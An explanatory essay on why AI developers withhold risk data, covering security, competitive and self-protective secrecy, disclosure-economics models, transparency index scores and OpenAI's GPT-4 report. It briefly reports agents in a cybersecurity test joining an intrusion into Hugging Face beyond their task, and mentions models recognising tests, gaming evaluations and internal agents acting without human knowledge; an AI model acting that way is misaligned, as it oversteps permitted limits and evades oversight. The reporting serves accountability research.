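# Security confidentiality and competitive secrecy in sharing AI risk data

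## What AI developers withhold, from whom and for what reasons

AI developers hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their systems are. They run most of the tests, keep the records of what went wrong, design the safeguards, and see how their employees work with models that no outsider has tried. They publish only part of this evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, lists training data, safety problems during development and the results of internal evaluations as information that developers have and outsiders often lack. If released, some of the withheld material would help criminals or hostile states, some would help competitors, and some would embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits. Arguments about what a developer should share usually depend on which of these reasons applies, and often more than one does.

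When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it decided to hide the model's raw chain of thought from users and show them a summary instead. A chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as the reasons. A company can monitor this reasoning for, say, an attempt to manipulate the user only if it has not trained the model to make the reasoning presentable, and unpolished reasoning may contain things the company does not want users to read.

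Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first took the opposite course. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would display its raw reasoning, partly so that people could check its answers. The company encrypted the rare passages with potentially harmful content on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and warned that attackers might study the rest to find ways around the safeguards. By late 2026, Anthropic was encrypting the reasoning it returned to programmers. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page, describes this as a defense against distillation, in this case training a model on a stronger model's output without permission. The page also gives a safety reason, which is that the copy can gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards against misuse. Such copying would cost Anthropic money and might endanger the public, and outsiders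 can't tell how much each concern influenced the decision.

OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss models partly separate the commercial reason for withholding raw reasoning from the safety reason. Anyone who runs these models can read their raw reasoning, so little commercial secret remains in it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* still advises builders not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content.

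Raw reasoning can also reveal misbehavior. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that joined the attack while recognizing that it was outside their task. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. A hundred short passages are far too few to train a rival model on, though their wording might reveal something about OpenAI's methods.

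### Three kinds of secrecy

Security confidentiality means withholding information because its release would help someone harm the public or break into systems. Competitive secrecy means withholding it because its release would help rival firms or weaken the holder's market position. Self-protective secrecy means withholding it because the holder fears embarrassment, liability or regulation. The terms describe reasons, so one document can fall under all three.

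Companies seldom say that they withhold information to protect themselves, and the evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. The researchers suggest that incentives explain the difference, because good capability scores sell a product, whereas a published risk may invite lawsuits. They infer this from the pattern of disclosure, and lack of effort also explains some gaps. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that its team was too busy.

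Competitive secrecy has its own body of law. Under the federal definition in the U.S. Code (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived manual for prosecutors, calls this definition "very broad."

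In AI, trade secret protection covers much more than source code and trained models. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists training data, computing resources, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a certain capability could qualify. The legal test for a trade secret does not consider danger, so a test result can be a valid trade secret and also be what the public most needs to know.

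The breadth of trade secret protection also encourages firms to overclaim it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a paradox in which an outsider cannot tell whether information qualifies as a trade secret without some disclosure, but disclosure may destroy the secret. Most firms therefore assert secrecy even where the information might not qualify. Hattingh notes that the question is often resolved only in court.

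### What outsiders cannot judge

Risk data is evidence about how dangerous an AI system is. The most familiar kind is evaluation results, which show, for example, whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. Readers need to know the test method to tell whether a reassuring score comes from a harmless model or a weak test. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, although such overlap can inflate a score. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, so outsiders could not tell in the meantime whether any safety testing had taken place.

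Without incident records, outsiders cannot tell whether a system's behavior was a one-off or part of a pattern, or find its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved. METR also wants investigators to be able to search training records for earlier episodes of the same behavior.

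Companies tend to disclose which safeguards they use, such as filters and monitoring systems, but not how well those safeguards work. Eight of the 13 companies in the index listed the measures they had trained into their models. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of whether their safeguards were effective. Without such tests, outsiders cannot estimate how often an attacker would get past them.

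Facts about training help to explain a model's behaviour and how far to trust other evidence about it. OpenAI, for example, argues against training a model's chain of thought to look acceptable. An outsider who does not know whether a developer has done this cannot tell how far to trust reasoning that shows no sign of a problem.

Finally, developers use unreleased models internally. Outsiders who know only the public products cannot judge what these models can do, what access they have or who monitors them. Four developers gave METR non-public information of this kind for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so that METR could assess whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without human knowledge or permission.

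### Who may know

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and recommended "tiered" disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. The argument for tiers is that a good reason to withhold information from one audience may not justify withholding it from another.

The public is the hardest audience to share risk data with, because attackers and competitors can read anything published. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. It also argues that companies can share sensitive commercial facts with a government at little risk if the government keeps them safe. Vendors do not always trust governments to do so. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), companies that sell AI to American public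 bodies worried that public-records laws would expose what they told these customers, and smaller firms without large legal departments worried most. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form* marks each entry for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for firms that build products on the model, and the authorities receive their entries only on request.

Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test models or check developers' claims. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that deep access would teach them how to bypass a model's safeguards, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. The paper proposes technical, legal and physical controls. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reported in October 2026 that measures under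 discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator stationed at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both measures address leaks to rivals without requiring a company to control what evaluators publish, so a company that wants such control has to justify it separately.

Competitive secrecy exists to keep information from rival developers, but for security purposes they may need it first, because someone who misuses one company's model can move to another's. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over eight months and notes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

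A firm's own staff already know much of what outsiders do not, so the dispute with them is over what they may disclose. In a 2024 letter reported by Computer Weekly, AI company employees argued that staff should remain free to take concerns to the public until there was an adequate process for raising them anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. They accepted that staff should use that process first once it existed.

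### Five questions for telling the reasons apart

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's motives, but they can ask about the information:

1. Who would suffer if it came out?
2. Which reader would do the harm?
3. Could a vetted reader see it safely?
4. Does the reason for secrecy expire?
5. Would a summary serve?

The answers about victims and culprits identify the kind of secrecy. An attacker who hurts the public points to security, and a rival who hurts the firm points to competition. If the "harm" would come from a court, a regulator or a disappointed customer, the firm is protecting itself. The other answers show how much secrecy a valid reason can justify. (METR applies four criteria of its own when it judges redactions in developers' reports.)

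Developers have both security and commercial reasons to withhold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model to harm the public, and a competitor could sell a copy. Evaluators can still test the model on the developer's machines without having the weights. The case for withholding weights weakens once equally capable models are free to download, and five of the 13 companies in the index publish the weights of their flagship models anyway. A summary of the weights would be meaningless, but a company can usefully describe how it guards them. Eight companies did so, and Wan and colleagues judged that this level of detail harms security little or not at all.

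An unpatched software flaw is the purest case of security confidentiality, because secrecy protects the software's users from attackers and has little to do with commercial rivalry. The finder must still tell at least one outsider, because whoever maintains the software has to write the fix. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes it after a fix or a deadline, so the secrecy is temporary. Until then, a notice that a serious flaw exists, without its location, is about as much as the public can safely be given.

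A company has stronger security reasons to withhold the details of a failed safety test than the fact that its model failed. If a model gives usable advice on growing a pathogen, for example, the prompts and answers could help an attacker, so the company has good reason to show them only to vetted specialists, at least until new safeguards block them. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* holds that companies can publish general details of a risk without undermining security, especially where other models have already shown it. A company that withholds even the fact that its model failed is mostly protecting itself. There is still a case for judging companies gently, because a firm that tests hard and reports honestly can look worse than one that never tested. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment calls in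 drafting and editing its Hugging Face report.

Disclosing how much computing was used to train a model would most likely harm the company by helping a rival work out how efficient its methods are. It is hard to see what an attacker would do with the number. A regulator could hold it safely, its commercial value fades as the model ages, and a rough range would be enough for most readers. AI21 Labs published a figure in 2024 (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations) but not in 2025. Across the industry, the models that outsiders believe took the most computing come from the developers that disclose least.

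### The claims of investors and of the public

The commercial case for secrecy is that finding something out costs more than copying it. IBM estimated that its small Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, of which only $2 million went on the final pre-training run. Another $2 million went on searching for good settings, which a rival who already knew them could skip. If competitors can see its methods, a company has less reason to pay for the experiments. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the reliance on trade secrets partly to the shortcomings of copyright and patents. It calls trade secret law perhaps the only reasonable way to protect source code, though a poor way to protect the public interest. Confidentiality can also increase sharing, because a company will tell a regulator or an evaluator more if it trusts them to keep the information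 secret.

The public has a claim to risk information because a catastrophe would largely harm people who never agreed to the risk and have no share in the profit. They can prepare only for dangers they know about. Transformer argues that when a company learns its model can explain new ways to make biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately so they can build defenses. Outsiders may also catch mistakes that a developer's own tests miss. None of this requires publishing weights or source code, and for much risk data the public's claim does not conflict with developers' claim to secrecy.

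Commercial secrecy and public disclosure conflict over testing methods and raw reasoning, where the commercially valuable detail may be the evidence itself. Hattingh gives the example of a new and efficient safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. A company could lawfully black out the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge the result. He accepts that firms have strong reasons to protect such secrets, but argues that commercial interest should give way where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk.

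He also warns that the choice may become harder to make later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court held that the government could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, although it could publish data submitted after the promise had lapsed. In 2002, a federal appeals court went further and struck down a state law on publishing the ingredients of tobacco products, without relying on an explicit promise. The court found that Philip Morris had a reasonable expectation of continued secrecy because tobacco companies had historically been free to keep their ingredients secret.

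## How each kind of secrecy distorts a shared estimate of risk

When a developer withholds a test result, outsiders can still draw conclusions from the silence. The reasonable conclusions depend on why developers stay silent. Economists worked out this logic in the 1980s, in papers about sellers and managers who know more than the people they deal with, and much of it applies to risk data.

As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose that many developers each have one test score for how safe their system is. The scores are spread evenly from 0 (most dangerous) to 100 (safest), so the true average is 50. Every developer wants outsiders to think well of its system. If a developer withholds its score, outsiders assume its system is as safe as the average system whose score is withheld.

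### If disclosure is free and truthful

Suppose first that publishing costs nothing and nobody can lie. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would assume a score of 50, so developers with scores above 50 would do better to publish. Outsiders would then assume that the silent developers scored between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so everyone above 25 would publish too. That average would then fall to 12.5, and so on until only a developer with a score of zero had nothing to gain by publishing.

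Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument with a box of apples. The buyer knows that the box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box vaguely but not falsely. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three." Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The salesman's best response to what Milgrom calls the buyer's "extreme skepticism" is to disclose everything.

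Self-protective secrecy fails in this setting because readers infer a bad score from a developer's silence. Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law requiring it is unnecessary and may do harm, since sellers who fear lawsuits will overwhelm buyers with irrelevant detail. Grossman also warned that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and urged "extreme caution" about the policy conclusion. A developer can hide a bad result from alert readers only if it has some other reason for silence that they find believable.

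### A cost of helping rivals

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the damage a firm suffers when competitors learn something useful. Smith's Stanford University slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the condition that determines which firms publish. A firm exactly at the threshold gains as much from publishing, after subtracting this cost, as from staying silent.

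Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing any score does a developer competitive harm equal to losing 15 points of perceived safety. If developers hide every score below a threshold *t*, the hidden scores average *t*/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − 15 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 30. The published scores then average 65. Readers who know the size of the competitive harm can work out that the hidden scores average 15 and correct for them. Readers who average only the published scores will overestimate the systems' average safety by 15 points, because the true average is 50.

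The threshold in this example is always twice the cost, so a firm hides fewer results when the commercial cost of disclosure is lower. Zhu, in slides summarizing Verrecchia's paper, suggests that the cost may fall over time, which would explain why some firms publish late. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that firms also disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. If the safety tests were so crude that even the best and worst results left readers' estimates between 25 and 75, a firm facing the same cost of 15 would hide 60% of its results instead of 30%.

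There is evidence that firms withhold commercially sensitive material even when outsiders know they have it. Smith points to studies showing that companies often redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Investors can see that a contract exists, so the company cannot pretend to have nothing to disclose. It more likely redacts the contract because disclosure would be costly.

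Fear of liability can have the same effect as fear of rivals. If a lawsuit over a published result would cost a developer as much as a competitor's gain would, the developer has as much reason to withhold the result. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested safe harbors, which would legally protect those who disclose a risk in good faith before they have a fix. This protection would lower the cost of disclosure, and therefore the threshold for it.

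Competitive secrecy can make the record look too alarming as well as too reassuring. Smith notes that disclosing good news puts a firm at a disadvantage when the news is also good for its competitors. A developer with an excellent score might hide it because the result would show rivals that a cheap safeguard works. If enough developers did so, the published record would overstate the danger of AI systems.

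### Valid reasons that outsiders cannot check

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information whose disclosure would not affect their firms' future earnings, such as forecasts of annual profits. In Dye's model, investors do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no information. The same reasoning applies to a developer that publishes nothing about biological weapons, for example, because outsiders often do not know whether it ran a test.

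Smith adds that the model can also describe managers who have information but cannot credibly convey it. Dye wrote about financial reporting, so treating a binding security reason as this kind of inability adapts the model. The adaptation assumes that some developers could not safely publish their result, whatever it was, and that outsiders cannot tell which developers these are.

Suppose that 20% of developers have such a reason, that it has nothing to do with their scores, and that there is no competitive cost. The other 80% are free to publish, but they can also claim a security reason they do not have. Let them hide every score below *t*. The silent group then consists of:

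- the 20% with a valid reason, who average 50
- a further 0.8 × *t*/100 of all developers, who are hiding bad scores and average *t*/2

The average score of the silent group is (10 + 0.004*t*²) / (0.2 + 0.008*t*). A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent between publishing *t* and being taken for an average silent developer, so this expression must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

0.004*t*² + 0.2*t* − 10 = 0,

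and the positive solution is about 31. Developers without a valid reason hide everything below that. About 45% of all results are missing, more than half of them without a valid reason, and the published results average about 65.

The outcome changes with the share of developers who have a valid reason:

| Developers with a valid reason | Others hide scores below | All results missing | Share of missing results without a valid reason | Published average |
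|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 22% | 78% | 59 |
| 20% | 31 | 45% | 55% | 65 |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% | 71 |

When valid reasons for withholding results are more common, more results go missing, but abuse accounts for a smaller share of them. If only one developer in twenty has a real security problem, more than three quarters of the missing results are withheld without a valid reason.

With 20% of developers excused, the published average is almost the same as with a competitive cost of 15. Someone who saw only the published scores could hardly tell the two situations apart. A count of all the tests developers ran would help, because 30% of the results are missing in one case and 45% in the other. The count would reveal very little to attackers or rivals.

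Readers who understand the situation will assign a score of 31 to every system whose score is withheld. This estimate will be right on average but badly wrong for particular systems, because readers can't distinguish a score of 90 withheld for a valid reason from a score of 5 withheld without one. An investor with shares in many firms can tolerate errors that cancel out, but one very dangerous system can do harm that the safety of the others does not offset.

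The amount a company publishes also does not show how safe its systems are, which is a reason not to read transparency scores as safety scores. Smith proves that when results are normally distributed, the probability of disclosure in Dye's model does not depend on the average result. In the example too, if readers knew that one group of developers had scores between 50 and 100, that group would still withhold 45% of its results.

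Real developers usually have both commercial secrets and possible security reasons for withholding results, and the effects reinforce each other. If publishing has a competitive cost of 15 and 20% of developers have a valid security reason not to publish, the others hide scores below about 48. About 58% of all results then go unpublished, and the published ones average 74.

### Missing data and biased data

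Much of the distortion so far comes from developers who claim a reason they do not have. Suppose instead that every developer is honest. Those with a valid security reason withhold their results, which are again 20% of the total, and the rest publish theirs.

If the valid reason for withholding results has nothing to do with the score, the withheld results are a random 20%. The published average stays at 50, and outsiders' estimate is less precise but not biased. If the reason applies to the most dangerous 20%, the published scores run from 20 to 100 and average 60. The same number of results is missing in both cases, and nobody has behaved badly in either. The second estimate is biased because whether a result was withheld depended on what it showed.

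*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), about a test of how well AI systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, gives a case close to the random one. Publishing the exact prompts could make misuse easier whether a given system passes or fails. The benchmark's designers recommend a form of tiered disclosure in which the public sees only aggregate results. Withholding the prompts does not have to remove any system's score from the record.

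Secrecy about a developer's stress tests of its own safeguards is more likely to bias the estimate. Results that reveal a hole give attackers something to use, so they are much less safe to publish than results that reveal none. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that disclosing details of internal monitoring could create security problems and damage a developer's reputation, and that developers may be reluctant to share stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. Whether the motive was security or self-protection, developers would withhold the same results, and the public record would look too reassuring.

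*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks, similarly distinguishes uneven silence from directional silence. Staff who list changes tend to record the ones they intended and miss the rest, so the record is uneven, but there is no reason for the omissions to favor the company. If the omissions do favor it, this kind of carelessness is a poor explanation. They still do not establish bad faith, because honestly withholding information for security can also favor the company.

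Withholding the most dangerous results biases the data, but if readers know the rule, it doesn't encourage developers to misuse secrecy. Readers will assume that a withheld score is about 10, so no developer with a score above 20 will want to withhold it. Random withholding doesn't bias the data by itself, but it lets developers hide bad scores among the results withheld at random.

### What a trusted reviewer changes

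Milgrom acknowledges that the full-disclosure result rests on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The public cannot verify this about an AI developer, but a reviewer with access to the withheld material might, and METR now does something like this for Anthropic.

In the earlier case where a random 20% of developers have a valid security reason for silence, a trusted reviewer could certify those reasons without releasing any secrets. Readers could then treat certified silence as neutral and assign it a score of 50. Developers without a certificate could no longer pass off their silence as a security measure, so Grossman's argument would apply to them again and they would all publish. The share of missing results would fall from 45% to 20%, and the published average would fall from about 65 back to 50.

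If there is also a competitive cost of 15, certification helps less. The threshold falls from 48 to 30, so 44% of results are still missing, but readers now know that developers who withhold results without a certificate have an average score of 15. This works only if the reviewer refuses to certify commercial reasons as security reasons. Otherwise, developers with scores below 30 can again hide their low scores, and readers who assume that certification is unrelated to the score will be too optimistic about them.

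A certificate of validity does not show how dangerous the withheld material is. The random 20% and the most dangerous 20% could both receive certificates for good reasons, yet readers should assign them average scores of 50 and 10, respectively. To correct the estimate, the reviewer also has to say whether the missing material would make the risk look higher or lower. The reviewer can often do this in one sentence, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

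### Lies, inattentive readers and more than one danger

Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers can be vague but not lie, because buyers can check claims or the law punishes lies. A buyer can count apples or weigh a diamond, but AI test scores are harder to check, and even an accurate score can mislead readers if the test is weak. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about gaming and about models that recognize when they are being tested. Secrecy can also make a score more trustworthy because, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* points out, the more of a test is public, the harder it is to show that developers did not train their models on it.

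Grossman suggests warranties as a substitute when buyers cannot verify a seller's claims. A car maker that cannot prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down, which would be expensive for a maker of bad cars. Warranties are of limited use for catastrophic risk because a company that promises to cover damage greater than its assets can lose only those assets, however dangerous its product is.

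The models also assume that readers notice silence and count it against the developer. If readers instead assumed that every silent developer scored 50, everyone below 50 would stay silent, and the published average would be 75 even if disclosure cost nothing and no developer had a security reason to withhold its score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes how silence could even count in a company's favor. If a company hosts an assessment and nobody publishes the findings, outsiders may take its participation as evidence that its practices are adequate.

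Even readers who draw the right inference may not act on it. Wan and colleagues observe that investors, the media and the public use published evaluations to decide which models are most useful. A customer who wants a good programming assistant may not care that the developer has said nothing about biological weapons, so the developer loses little by keeping quiet. Most of the people who would bear the risk are not its customers, so they cannot punish it by refusing to buy.

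However, Smith cites research finding that managers publish forecasts of bad results more often than these models predict. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but some want a reputation for honesty, and others fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late. AI developers may have similar reasons to report bad results, though this evidence comes from corporate finance.

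Grossman also concedes, in a footnote, that buyers must know what to ask. A house can have so many possible defects that a buyer does not know which to ask about, and a legal duty to disclose known defects seems to help in such cases. The problem is worse with AI systems. Outsiders can be suspicious when a developer omits a familiar test, but they will not notice if it leaves out the result of a test they have never heard of, or a report of strange behavior that only its staff have seen.

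Finally, safety does not fall on a single scale. A system may be harmless in biology and dangerous in cybersecurity, and a developer with many results can publish only the flattering ones. Milgrom studied a version of the model in which the buyer can take in only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones. Suppose a developer has ten independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and readers will look at only three. On average, the best three will have a mean of about 82, although the mean of all ten is 50 and every published number is true. Alert readers will discount the three scores, but they can infer only that the other seven are no higher than the lowest one shown. Jackson and colleagues reach a related conclusion about formal estimates of AI risk. Such estimates cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so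 many may be lower bounds, which makes them a weak basis for declaring a system safe.

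## OpenAI's GPT-4 report and the decline in published detail since

Outsiders usually have to guess why a developer has left something out. In March 2023, OpenAI told them. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reason for omitting:

- the model's architecture, including its size
- the hardware and the amount of computing used to train it
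- how OpenAI put together the training dataset
- the training method

The report does disclose that GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using human feedback. It also contains pages of exam scores and a long account of risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks.

OpenAI published a result about GPT-4's training without revealing how much computing the training took. A language model's average error, called its loss, falls predictably as developers use more computing power to train it. OpenAI took models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing and fitted them to the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing used and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The published graph measures computing as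 a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers can see that the prediction worked but can't place another company's model on the same curve.

OpenAI also planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name the parties or set a date.

In interviews that week, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as a reason for withholding details. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," he told The Verge's Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He expected that to change as models became capable of more harm. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports the same ranking. The technical report itself gives both reasons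 for every omitted item without ranking them.

Some observers suspected a third reason, that the training data included copyrighted material and OpenAI feared lawsuits. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

Critics argued that the omissions made GPT-4 harder to use safely. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic said he would not trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow, and that GPT-4's users could not tell what its training had lacked. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a computer security paper, similarly notes that the report lacks almost all the details needed to understand the model's architecture. But *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits OpenAI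 with setting a precedent by publishing test scores, safety disclosures and limitations together. Both assessments are fair, since OpenAI described GPT-4's behavior at length but wrote very little about how it built the model.

### OpenAI's earlier plans for secrecy

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to collaborate freely with other researchers. When Vincent asked why it had changed course, Sutskever said, "Flat out, we were wrong." But in January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, he had already written to its co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to share less as the company got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science." He worried that an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use open research to build an unsafe system, but he thought openness would help with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published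 the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its founding mission.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term. Later, openness about code and science could bring the leading developers so close together that none could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. Openness about safety techniques and goals looked beneficial in the long term too.

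If Bostrom is right, keeping secrets from rivals can protect the public, provided that the leading developer uses its lead to be careful. This makes competitive secrecy harder to tell apart from security confidentiality, because a company would withhold the same facts from the same people in either case. How the company uses its lead is better evidence of its motive than what it withholds. OpenAI told Kahn that it had spent about six months after GPT-4's main training making the model safer and easier to use. That is some evidence of caution, although a company interested only in sales would also want its product to be easier to use.

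In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns" would lead it to publish less of its research, while sharing safety research would become more important. The charter did not give competition as a reason for publishing less, but five years later it was the main one.

OpenAI had acted on the security argument in February 2019, when it withheld the full version and source code of GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. It cited the danger of misuse, but gave some news outlets access to a demonstration. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought the danger overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. It reported that readers found the text convincing and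 that extremists could adapt the model for propaganda, but that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In 2025, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had worked closely on the release, objected that this rewrote history. He said the company had released the model step by step and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to delay a release. The lack of observed misuse doesn't settle the argument, because GPT-2 may have been harmless all along or the delay may have helped people prepare. But OpenAI eventually ended its secrecy about GPT-2, which allowed others to check its fears, whereas the GPT-4 report set no end point for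 its secrecy.

### What the transparency index measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough measure of disclosure since the GPT-4 report. In its third edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 kinds of information about their flagship models, awarding one point for each kind disclosed. Of the 100 items, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. Two researchers scored each item independently, and the companies could then contest the result.

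The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) identifies four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and their effects on society. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the index as in its third edition.

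The 17-point fall overstates how much individual companies changed. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Most of the drop came from changes in which companies the index covered, and the four added in 2025 averaged less than 22. The researchers also replaced 55 of the 100 items and modified another 36. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the new edition set a stricter standard for several items, and notes that the average was still four points higher than in 2023.

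Even so, seven of the nine companies scored lower, and some had clearly stopped publishing information they used to disclose. OpenAI, whose score fell from 49 to 35, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Withholding the name protects very little unless OpenAI had changed providers. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training dataset. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

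Scores on particular subjects are more informative about risk than the totals. These are the percentages of available points that some of the companies earned from Wan and colleagues, with their totals out of 100:

| Company | Total | Properties of training data | Compute | Model information | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
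| Google | 41 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | 44% | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 20% | 11% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's row resembles its GPT-4 report, with nothing on model size, data or compute but a good deal on risks and safeguards. The pattern is reversed for Alibaba, which lets anyone download its flagship model.

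More recent counts suggest that developers still usually withhold training data and code, even for free models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable downloadable models and found none released with a full account of how the training data was put together. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), summarizing Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that developers release most models without the code used to build them.

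OpenAI does document its open-weight models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models each scored 31 out of 42, against an average of 26.9.

### Whom the missing details would help

Some companies have told the index's researchers why they withhold information. Anthropic gave the same sentence for 27 of the 100 items, about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property, without mentioning security. Google, like OpenAI in 2023, cited both competition and security. It argued that compute figures would give competitors an idea of its methods, and that bad actors could combine the figures with other details to reverse-engineer its systems and find weaknesses.

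Google's security argument is weak, since compute figures and hardware details are of little use to an attacker who would still have to train a model. Sutskever said building GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI's staff a very long time, and few groups outside rival companies could have attempted it in 2023. Compute figures do help outsiders forecast what the next, larger model will be able to do.

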